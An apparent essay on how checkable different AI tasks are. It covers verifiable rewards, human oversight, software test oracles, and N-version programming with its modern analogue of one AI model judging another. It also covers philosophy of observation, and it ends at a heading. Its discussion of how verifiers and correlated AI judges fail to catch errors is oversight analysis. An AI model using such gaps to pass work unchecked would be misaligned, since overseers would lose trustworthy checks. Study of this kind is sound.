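# Why verifiable physical outcomes make some AI tasks easier to oversee than others

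## What it means to check an AI system's work

Checking an AI system's work means finding out whether its output is correct, or good enough to use, without relying on the system's own account of it. Software testers call any means of doing this an oracle. An oracle can be a person, such as an engineer who reads a piece of code, or a program, such as one that checks a mathematical proof line by line. Some outputs are easy to check. For others, the only known check takes years or is dangerous, and some have no known check. This matters because training AI systems and supervising them in use both require a way to tell good work from bad.

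### How a score trains a model

Many current AI systems run on a language model, a program that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. After the model has learned from a large body of text, its developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward signal. The training program then adjusts the model's internal settings to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

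*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes a common version of the procedure. The model makes several attempts at one problem. An automatic check, called a verifier, scores each attempt by comparing it with a reference solution, and the training program calculates how far each score is above or below the group's average. For example, if two of eight attempts at an algebra problem are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong answers 0, the average is 0.25. The right attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below, so training makes the right ones more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all eight attempts get the same score, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the verifier marks a wrong answer as right, training reinforces it as strongly as it would a right answer.

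The score can come from two main sources, which *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compares. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. That prediction is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check replaces the second model. For a sum, the reward is 1 if the model's answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the reward may depend on unit tests, small programs that run the code and check whether it does what it should. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) adds an example from image analysis, where the score depends on how much the region the model marks overlaps a reference region.

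A verifiable reward can differ from the ground truth, which is the fact that a check should track, such as whether a sum is right or a program works. For example, the person who made an answer key may have made mistakes. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes rewards from deterministic checkers as reliable and not directly open to manipulation by the model. That seems fair for sums, but it is too generous to software tests, for reasons explained below.

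Overseers must also choose which part of the work to score. Outcome supervision rewards the final result. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes its simplest form, in which every token of a correct response gets +1 and every token of an incorrect one gets −1. A lucky guess after muddled reasoning therefore gets the same reward as a sound derivation, and a sound derivation with a slip in its last line is penalized throughout. Process supervision avoids both problems by rewarding the steps instead, but only if someone or something can judge each step.

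### What an overseer does

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when they need to reduce a risk. The European Union's AI Act requires this oversight for high-risk systems.

People can oversee an AI system during its design, while it runs, and later when they inspect its errors, according to *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025). Before the system acts, people decide what it may do and test it. While it runs, they can stop it or correct it, as when a radiologist fixes an AI-written report on a particular patient. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) uses "overseer" only for someone who is outside the normal chain of decisions and can step in, not for someone whose approval the chain requires. Afterward, people review what the system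 did and repair or retrain it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) concerns this last kind of oversight, with periodic reviews and delayed corrections. The delay is tolerable when someone can still undo the mistake.

At every one of these points, the overseer has to recognise a mistake. Gaube and colleagues argue that overseers can intervene only if they understand that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. They warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for harms they have no power to prevent. A radiologist can check an AI system's work against the scan, but an overseer with no equivalent of the scan may have full authority to stop the system and no good grounds for doing so.

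### Five tasks and their checks

How much an overseer or a verifier has to go on varies enormously from task to task.

| Task | What counts as a check | Who or what performs it | How long it takes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | A proof checker accepts every step | Software, plus experts who vet the statement | Minutes, even for a huge proof | Whether the formal statement is the intended one; an explanation people can follow |
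| Fixing a software bug | Failing tests now pass and the other tests still pass | A test program | Usually minutes | Readability, unstated requirements, long-term effects |
| Making a more conductive film | A conductivity measurement | A robot with a probe and an X-ray instrument | About half an hour, including making the film | Bare patches; performance outside the laboratory |
| Recommending a diet | The health of people who follow it, against that of people who do not | Researchers running a trial | Years | Effects that appear after the trial; people unlike its participants |
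| Judging whether a new AI system is safe | No single check; trial runs, inspection and the record in use | Developers and outside evaluators | No natural end | Rare failures and situations that nobody tried |

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long, too long for any person to read, but it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recorded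 that one checker took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 parallel processor threads and another took just under 28 minutes on 80.

A checker establishes that a proof proves the formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns whole numbers greater than zero, but an obvious two-line version in Lean is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The same post reports that of 290 AI-generated results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI had not claimed that it did). For the Riemann hypothesis, the risk of a mismatch between the formal and intended statements was small, since experts had already vetted the statement in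 Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Human understanding of the proof lagged further behind. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a working guide for human readers, had reached 265 pages two days after the release and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. OpenAI, which introduced it, described scoring each repair with two groups of tests. The first group fails on the faulty code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second group passed before the repair and should still pass afterward, which shows that the repair hasn't broken anything else those tests cover.

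METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied whether AI-written fixes that pass a software project's tests are good enough to be accepted. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those, so METR scaled its results to allow for reviewers' inconsistency. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some were merely untidy, while others broke other code or failed to solve the problem. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and none of the models had a chance to revise their fixes, so the fraction may well be different now.

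Tests can also reject working solutions. OpenAI later audited a part of the benchmark that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those problems had tests flawed in this way. METR found only one such case among 27 problems. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI examined the problems where flawed tests were most likely. According to a further OpenAI analysis of coding benchmarks, these flaws arise because people often wrote the tests to validate one particular change, not to define what any good solution must do.

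A fuller check is possible but takes a lot of work to build. For *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers wrote down what would make them accept a change, spending more than 40 hours on each task. On the harder version in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the best model at its launch in October scored 45.5%. Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, says models still struggle with unstated constraints and with the long-term consequences of their changes.

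*A self-driving laboratory advances the Pareto front for material properties* (MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues, 2022) describes a robotic laboratory called Ada that was used to look for ways of making conductive palladium films at low temperatures. Ada mixed a solution, dropped it on a glass slide, baked it and measured the result, and an algorithm then chose the next recipe. Ada made about two samples an hour without human help, and 253 in all.

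This looks like the plainest case of letting nature decide, yet a fair amount of inference goes into the number. Conductivity, σ, comes from the formula

σ = (ln 2 / π) × (d*I*/d*V*) × (1/*t*)

where d*I*/d*V* is how much the current through the film rises with the voltage, and *t* is the film's thickness. A probe measured the first quantity at 97 points on each sample. The thickness was an estimate, which the team derived from the film's X-ray signal after calibrating the instrument on reference films. Repeat measurements varied by something like 20%. The films were also patchy, and the analysis dropped every point with zero conductance before taking the average, so a film with bare spots could still score well. The algorithm was improving a proxy. The team dealt with this sensibly, by spraying three of the recipes onto larger areas, where the films came out more even and conductivity still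 rose with temperature.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei gives the example of a rule to eat only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose this diet in a moment, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits a general population. Body weight after a month or blood cholesterol can be measured sooner, but these are proxies, and a diet could improve both and still do harm over twenty years.

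The ground truth for a safety judgement includes what a system would do in circumstances that have not arisen yet. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that one successful run shows that a system can do a task but provides little evidence about rare failures. If a system does something disastrous in one long task out of a thousand, the chance that a thousand independent trial runs all go well is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a spotless record would not be surprising. More trials help only to the extent that they resemble real use. Evaluators also have to rule out some trials, because a failure would itself cause the harm they want to prevent.

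### Physical and cheaply checkable are different things

A physical outcome is a change in the material world that somebody can measure after an AI system acts or advises. Among the five cases, tasks with physical outcomes are not consistently easier to check than tasks without them. The film and the diet both have physical outcomes, but the diet's effects take years to check. The proof has no physical outcome, yet its check is the quickest and most exact of the five relative to the size of the work. Other work without a physical outcome can be slow to check. Wei notes that verifying every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

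The proof checker and the probe both supply evidence from outside the model's own narrative. Zhu and Cai call a system's success verifiable when such evidence can confirm it. A persuasive description of a film, for example, does not change its conductivity. Physical measurement has the advantage of providing this independence with almost no extra effort, but it is slower than checking with software. Ada used up its supplies after 40 to 60 samples, about a day's work, whereas a software verifier can score many attempts at once. Wei thinks this difference in iteration speed is why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

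A check is usually called "cheap" because it takes little effort to run, even if it took a lot of work to create. A competition problem is trivial to mark with an answer key, but someone had to write the key. Similarly, maintainers spent 40 hours on each FrontierCode task. The work required can also fall. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Checking mathematics came to require much less work in the meantime, although mathematics had not become any more physical.

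People draw three different conclusions from this. One is to train AI systems where a dependable check exists, and to trust their work as far as that check covers it. Another is that the most important work has no easy or safe check. Safety judgements are the leading example, and for many of them, competent experts may disagree about what would count as success. The third is that people can build good substitutes where no ready-made check exists. *Soft-SVeRL* tries to do this by constructing a reward from the question and the response alone.

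## How software testers decide whether an output is right

Software testers have worked on how to check outputs since the 1970s, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the first use of the term "test oracle" to work by the computer scientist William Howden in 1978. A test needs an input for the program and an oracle to judge the output. Researchers have found good ways to generate inputs automatically, but having many inputs is of limited use if a person has to judge each output by hand. Barr and colleagues consider the shortage of automatic oracles a major bottleneck in testing.

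### Programs without an oracle

In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker questioned the "oracle assumption", the belief that a tester can routinely tell whether an output is correct. She called a program non-testable if no oracle for it exists, or if determining the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice.

Some non-testable programs are written to find an answer that nobody knows yet. Others produce so much output that nobody can check all of it, even if any single line would be easy to check. Weyuker also included programs whose tester has misunderstood the specification, the statement of what the program should do. The tester's check may work perfectly, but it compares the output with the answer to a different problem. This seems the most dangerous case, because the tester has no reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

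Testers often know enough to reject an answer even without an oracle. If a program calculates a large company's total assets and prints $300, an accountant can see that this is wrong without knowing the right figure. Weyuker calls this kind of knowledge a partial oracle. Testers can use it to reject absurd answers, but not wrong answers that look plausible.

A partial oracle can be quite tight. Suppose a tester wants to check a program's value for sin 42° and has no table of sines. The tester does know that sin 30° is 0.5 and sin 45° is about 0.7071. Since the sine rises between 0° and 90°, sin 42° must be less than 0.7071. The curve also bulges upward over this range, so it lies above the straight line that joins the two known points. At 42°, which is twelve fifteenths of the way from 30° to 45°, the height of that line is

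0.5 + (12/15) × (0.7071 − 0.5) ≈ 0.6657

The tester can therefore reject any output below 0.6657 or above 0.7071 without knowing that the right value is about 0.6691. A wrong output of 0.68 would still pass.

Another possible check uses the identity sin² *x* + cos² *x* = 1. The tester runs the program's sine and cosine functions on the same angle, squares the results and adds them. This can't find an error in the sine if the program calculates the cosine from it, as √(1 − sin² *x*). If such a program wrongly gave 0.9 for sin 42°, it would give about 0.436 for the cosine, and the squares would still add up to 1.

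### Sound checks and complete checks

Barr and colleagues put these ideas into formal terms. A test oracle *D* is a function that takes a record *a* of what a tester did to a program and how the program responded, and returns true if the behaviour is acceptable and false if it is not. It may have no verdict on some records. The ground truth *G* is an imaginary oracle that has a verdict on every record and is always right. Then

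*D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*)

*D* is complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*)

A sound check accepts only correct work, and a complete check accepts all correct work. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a check that rejects everything is sound and a check that accepts everything is complete. The range check on sin 42° is complete because the right value lies inside the range, but it is unsound because it also accepts 0.68. A check that accepts only the exact characters "0.6691" is sound but incomplete, since it rejects the more precise 0.66913. The software tests that METR and OpenAI examined were neither sound nor complete. Barr and colleagues note that an oracle cannot, in general, be both.

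They also allow for oracles whose verdicts vary from run to run, but require the chance of a right verdict to exceed one half by a definite margin, because repeated runs can then bring the answer as close to certain as needed. For example, if an oracle is right 60% of the time on a given case and its runs are independent, the majority of 101 runs will be right about 98% of the time. But if the same flaw in the oracle affects every run on that case, all 101 may give the same wrong verdict.

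### Where oracles come from

Barr and colleagues sort oracles by the source of their verdicts. A specified oracle relies on a formal statement of what the program should do. For example, a stack is a store in which the last item in is the first out, so adding an item and then removing the top item should leave the stack as it was, unless it was full. A computer can run the program and check the result against this rule. Most programs have no formal specification, though, and those that exist soon fall out of date. A specification may also be so abstract that somebody has to work out what it implies for a particular output.

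A derived oracle comes from other material the tester has, such as an earlier version of the program, its documentation or records of past runs. If a repair is meant to change only part of a program, for example, the old version can serve as the oracle for the rest, but any old errors there then count as correct. Some tools try to infer rules from past runs, but these rules can be wrong, and people are poor at identifying the wrong ones. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people misclassified half of the incorrect rules one such tool had inferred.

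An implicit oracle catches faults that are obvious in almost any software, such as a crash or a failure to release memory, so it requires no knowledge of the particular program. Testers can therefore feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and wait for it to break, a method called fuzzing. Fuzzing finds many security flaws, but a program can give the wrong answer every time without crashing.

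When none of these is available, a person has to judge the output. Barr and colleagues call this effort the human oracle cost and describe two ways to reduce it. Testers can give people fewer and shorter tests that still exercise the same parts of the program, or they can make each test easier to understand. For instance, random strings of characters are hard to judge, and in one set of case studies people evaluated tests more accurately and quickly when the strings resembled natural language.

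Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on test oracles, which are ways of deciding whether a program's output is right. Of these, 317 concerned specified oracles, which check output against a formal specification, and only 56 concerned what to do without an automatic oracle. Yet Barr and colleagues say most testers in industry have neither a formal specification nor an automatic partial oracle.

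### Metamorphic testing

Chen, Cheung and Yiu's *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) introduced a kind of derived oracle that works even when nobody knows the right answer to any single test. The tester takes a test that the program seems to have passed, builds another test from it, and checks whether the two results are consistent with each other.

Barr and colleagues illustrate this with a program that calculates the exponential function, *e*ˣ. The tester starts from a property that the true function must have, called a metamorphic relation. Here it is

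*e*ᵃ × *e*⁻ᵃ = 1

for every number *a*. The tester runs the program on 0.3 and gets, say, 1.3499, which may or may not be right. The relation then supplies the next test, which is to run the program on −0.3. If the result is 0.7408, the product of the two is 1, allowing for rounding, and the program passes. Now suppose that a faulty program uses the rough approximation 1 + *x* + *x*²/2. It gives 1.345 and 0.745, whose product is about 1.002. The tester has found an error without ever learning the value of *e*⁰·³.

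A program that calculates 2ˣ by mistake would pass. It gives about 1.231 and 0.812, whose product is again 1. Since the relation holds for powers of any positive number, the tester could try a thousand values of *a* without finding the error. One known value, *e*¹ ≈ 2.718, would expose it. Like the range check on the sine, this relation is complete but unsound. Several different relations catch more errors than one relation tested many times, as long as they do not all hold for the same wrong function.

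Relations need not involve arithmetic. Researchers have used them to test search engines, where nobody can list all the pages a query should find. A search for pages that contain either of two words should find at least as many pages as a search for one of the words alone. If it finds fewer, something is wrong. Discovering useful relations is the hard part, and it takes knowledge of the subject. Barr and colleagues call automating this step the biggest challenge in the field.

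### A second program as the check

When no oracle exists, a tester can also have a different team write the program again, perhaps in a different programming language. Davis and Weyuker called the second version a pseudo-oracle. The tester runs both versions on the same inputs and accepts the outputs if they agree. If they differ, at least one version is wrong.

Engineers have used the same idea, called N-version programming, in working systems. Several versions of a program run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. With only two versions, a disagreement can trigger a safe response instead. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) cites a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between two programs disconnected the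 system that controlled the wing's slats and flaps, and the crew could still land safely without it.

If each of two programs fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million. Failures in redundant hardware can be close to independent, because parts wear out at different times. But Eckhardt and colleagues point out in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* that this does not immediately follow for design faults in software. If two programmers misunderstand the same piece of geometry, their programs can fail on the same inputs.

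Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program, part of an imaginary anti-missile system, had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. For each input, it evaluated 15 conditions, such as whether a set of radar points would fit inside a circle of a given size, and produced 241 yes-or-no results. The students received 15 worked examples, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be included in the experiment.

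The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of another program, which had already undergone several million tests. This "gold program" was their oracle. If it shared a fault with all the others, the experiment would have missed that fault, and the programs would have failed together even more often than the researchers reported.

Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others gave the right output on more than 99% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 127 inputs on which two or more failed together. There were 1,255, which is about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, so chance is not a plausible explanation. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

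Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Other faults arose in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle between two of the points, seen from the third, is either 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson found that about half of all the faults involved two or more programs. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, or that ordinary testing removes individual slips and leaves common misconceptions behind. They didn't blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment.

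### The dispute over the experiment

The result annoyed some supporters of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several former students. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) quotes their objections at length. The critics argued that the experiment had not really tested their method because it used "classroom programmers", a casual process, too few acceptance tests and too small a problem. They also said their own experiment, with six programs in six languages, had found very few identical faults.

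Knight and Leveson replied that two programs with different faults can still fail on the same input, which makes the vote go wrong, so the critics should not have counted only identical faults. The critics had not tested whether failures were independent. Their specification was also ten times as long and prescribed some of the algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ. Knight and Leveson noted that a NASA group led by Eckhardt had since run a similar experiment, with 20 programs from four universities, and had also rejected independence. John Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to that group.

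Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument about independence. Their critics reasonably objected to the use of students and small programs, but gave no evidence that larger programs written by professionals would fail independently.

The figures from the 1986 experiment give the critics more support on whether a second or third program is worth having. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while a majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. Voting was therefore a big improvement, though it would have failed on only about one input in a million if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson objected to relying on the method for extremely high reliability where lives were at stake, but they never said it was useless.

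Regulators usually interpreted the rules for critical aircraft systems as allowing no more than one failure in a billion hours of operation, which is more than 100,000 years. Nobody can run two programs long enough to observe how often they fail together when failures are that rare. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs in such systems fail independently, and that the subjective arguments for this assumption are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

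### One AI model as a check on another

AI has made second opinions easy to get. Developers can have one model review another's work, or ask several models and take the majority answer. Both methods are pseudo-oracles, and they are less useful the more often the models make the same mistakes.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 admission tests. Of those 48, 27 never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest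 circle that contains them, which can be much smaller.

A majority vote of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues treat this as strong support for the method, but one very bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and voting is good at suppressing a single outlier. Voting was less effective at removing shared mistakes. In each of the three programming languages, two or more programs failed together on 419 inputs, and the worst trios also failed 419 times.

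In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company were more likely to make the same errors, but so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This tended to overrate models weaker than the one supplying the key, because wrong answers that matched the key were marked correct, and to underrate stronger ones.

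Newer models have not escaped this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time on a standard set of comparisons, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. To express what this does to a panel of *n* judges with average error correlation ρ, they use the formula

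*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

which gives the number of independent judges that would carry as much information about the average error. For these three judges it is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

Shared errors weaken a check more than one might expect from the correlation. Two of these judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Suppose one such model makes a choice and another checks it by choosing again, and each is wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, the checker would agree with 8% of the first model's wrong choices. At 7.7 times that rate, it would agree with about 62% of them, so it would miss most of the first model's errors despite being right 92% of the time. The share of all choices that are both wrong and approved would rise from 0.6% to nearly 5%.

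*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often a verifier accepts the worker's actual errors, since a verifier with good overall accuracy can still accept a large share of those errors.

Agreement among many models can be misleading for the same reason. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families made judgments such as whether one sentence follows from another. By the same formula, they were equivalent to about two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel, or better. Kohli took the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators as correct, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity is less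 likely to explain the errors in the programs that used the wrong circle.

Other evidence, however, suggests that a second model can catch many errors the first misses when a task can go wrong in many different ways. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compares three leading models that checked long research and coding tasks against lists of requirements. Their sets of errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research and 20.6% on coding, partly because some models were stricter than others. This does not mean their errors were independent. If two judges each erred at random on a tenth of the items, both would be wrong on only about 5% of the items that either got wrong. In a small experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), one review by the model that had written the work and one by a different model together found 56.7% of planted errors,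 while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. The second model may simply have been a better reviewer, however.

Choosing a different company's model is therefore a weak guarantee of independence. Choosing a weaker model can add more independence, but that model is less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90% to 91.5%. But the three leading models from different companies were more accurate without the small models, at 93.3%.

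A more promising approach is to give the reviewer different evidence. If one model writes a report from an outdated document and another reviews it against the same document, they will probably agree, and both may be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* finds that a reviewer adds most when it reads evidence that the first model did not use. A reviewer that runs the code or consults a newer document can find errors it would miss with only the original material, even if it is the same model that did the work.

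Developers can also measure how much two models' errors overlap and account for it. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of judge and judged model against known answers, and Hossain and colleagues propose using a small set of trusted examples. In both cases, somebody has to establish the right answers to those examples by other means, which is hardest for tasks that lack an oracle.

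## What can be observed and what must be inferred

Physical measurement seems a good source of right answers, because a thermometer's reading is not affected by the misconceptions of a programmer or an AI model. Somebody still has to work out what the reading indicates, since an instrument gives only a number, a picture or a flash of light. Philosophers of science have argued for about a century over how much of this process is observation, how much is inference, and whether the difference matters.

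### Reports that anyone could confirm

The logical empiricists, a movement of twentieth-century philosophers, wanted to explain why good scientific theories deserve more trust than astrology or propaganda. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), they based their explanation on observation reports. A scientist deduces from a theory what someone should observe in an experiment, then compares this with a report of what someone did observe. The comparison does little to test the theory unless people can agree on the report.

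Carl Hempel proposed that observation reports should describe "intersubjectively ascertainable" facts, which different people can confirm for themselves, such as a pointer lining up with a mark on a dial or the clicking of a Geiger counter. Some philosophers thought reports of private experience were safest, since people can hardly be mistaken about how things look to them. Hempel objected that nobody else can inspect a chemist's experience of a litmus solution looking red. The appeal to shared evidence also had a political use. Nazi ideologues held that Einstein's physics suited Jewish minds and that German students should not have to learn it. The logical empiricists answered that the evidence for a theory is the same whoever examines it.

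Carrying out the plan in full required a language that could describe observations without assuming any theory. Nobody found one, and most philosophers have stopped looking. People with rival theories can still agree on much of what they observe. The eighteenth-century chemists Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both tested gases by adding nitric oxide to them over water and noting how the water level changed. They reported the same water levels but interpreted them differently. Priestley thought the change indicated the gas's content of phlogiston, a substance he believed burning releases. Lavoisier came to think that it indicated oxygen.

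### Van Fraassen's line

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen distinguished between observable and unobservable things, rather than between two kinds of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* gives his rough test as whether people would observe a thing without instruments if it were present to them in the right circumstances. Jupiter's moons are observable because an astronaut near them could see them with the naked eye. Blood platelets and electrons are unobservable because nobody could see them unaided from any position.

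Van Fraassen calls a theory empirically adequate if all its claims about observable things are true. Observable things include those that nobody has looked at or ever will, so even believing that a theory is empirically adequate goes well beyond the evidence. For him, to accept a theory is to believe that it is empirically adequate and commit to working with it. A physicist can accept the theory of electrons, design experiments with it, and remain undecided about whether electrons exist. Van Fraassen allows belief in electrons, but argues that science does not require it and that it adds a risk of error, since a theory can be right about everything observable and wrong about the rest.

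Scientific realists hold that science aims at the truth about both what can be observed and what must be inferred. Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if realism were false. Van Fraassen replied that scientists keep only the theories that succeed, so it is no surprise that those theories predict well. That answer seems too easy to me when a theory goes on to succeed in new kinds of experiment, since those experiments played no part in its selection.

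Grover Maxwell, in *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962), had already attacked the idea that such a line could matter. Maxwell imagined a scientist called Jones who guesses, before microscopes exist, that tiny organisms called "crobes" spread disease. Jones's advice to avoid the sick and disinfect what they touch cuts the death rate by 40% in ten years. Philosophers object that crobes are too small to see and may be just a convenient fiction, but somebody later invents a microscope that makes them visible.

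Maxwell's main argument was that observation gradually becomes inference. People look through a window pane, glasses, binoculars, a weak microscope and a powerful one. It would be odd to say that they observe the rain when the window is open and only infer it when the window is shut. Anyone may draw a line in this series for convenience, but whether a thing exists can't depend on where they draw it.

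Van Fraassen grants that "observable" is vague but thinks clear cases on either side are enough. People can open a window to see what they saw through the glass, and they can walk up to what they saw through binoculars, but they can't shrink to the size of a platelet to see it without a microscope. He also compares a jet's vapor trail with an electron's track in a cloud chamber, a box of vapor in which charged particles leave visible trails. Similar physical processes produce both, but an observer can look ahead of the vapor trail and see the jet, while nobody can see the electron this way.

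This deals with the vagueness but does not explain why the limits of human eyesight should matter so much. Paul Churchland raised this objection, noting that people just happen to be able to change their position but not their size. He also imagined humanoids born with an electron microscope attached to the left eye, who would count viruses among the things that exist. Van Fraassen answered that viruses become observable if we admit the humanoids to our scientific community, and that otherwise the humanoids are just reliable instruments. This answer is consistent, but it makes the limit of what is observable depend on who counts as one of us, which has no bearing on whether the humanoids' reports about viruses are accurate.

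### Instruments that agree

In *Microscopes* (1983), Ian Hacking began with the more practical question of how a biologist can tell a real structure from an artifact produced by the instrument or the preparation of the specimen. The risk of confusing the two was once so great that Xavier Bichat, a founder of the study of tissues, banned microscopes from his laboratory in 1800. Hacking thought the ban was perfectly sensible for its time.

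Hacking gives the example of small dots, called dense bodies, that appear in blood platelets under an electron microscope. Richard Skaer, who was teaching Hacking, expected to prove that they were artifacts. The test used slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, so that biologists could find the same part of a cell again. An electron microscope forms its picture from electrons that pass through the specimen, while a fluorescence microscope uses light that a stained specimen gives off. Both showed the same arrangement of dots in the same squares, and within five minutes of looking at the pictures Skaer knew that the dots were not artifacts. Hacking argues that it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if two unrelated physical processes kept producing identical patterns that were not in the cell.

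Hacking also argues from the grid. Its makers draw it large with pen and ink, shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. Almost any kind of microscope then shows the same letters in the same places. Hacking thinks only someone who doubts everything could deny that the disc carries a lettered grid too small to see with the naked eye.

Van Fraassen replies that saying "we made it that way" assumes the shrinking worked, which is the point in dispute. Agreement between microscopes proves that the structure is real only if persistent similarities must have a true explanation, and he rejects that premise. *Constructive Empiricism Now* (van Fraassen, 2001) instead treats instruments as engines that create new things to see, much as sunlight and rain create a rainbow. Many people can see a rainbow and a camera can record it, yet there is no arch in the sky. Anyone can compare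 a tree's reflection in a pond with the tree itself, but a biologist who sees a paramecium, a single-celled creature, through a microscope can only postulate that the image corresponds to it. Van Fraassen adds that he would not much mind losing the argument over optical microscopes, as long as there is still a line somewhere between the observable and the unobservable.

A person can hold this position without contradiction, but it doesn't explain why instruments agree, and it gives little help to a biologist deciding whether to rely on a microscope. Hacking's argument does help, but as with N-version programming, agreement counts as evidence only to the extent that the errors are independent. Two microscopes that use different physics may still examine the same slice of tissue, and if the slicing damaged the cell, the damage could appear in both pictures. Hacking therefore calls agreement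 an excellent reason for belief but not a conclusive one.

### What a thermometer reading assumes

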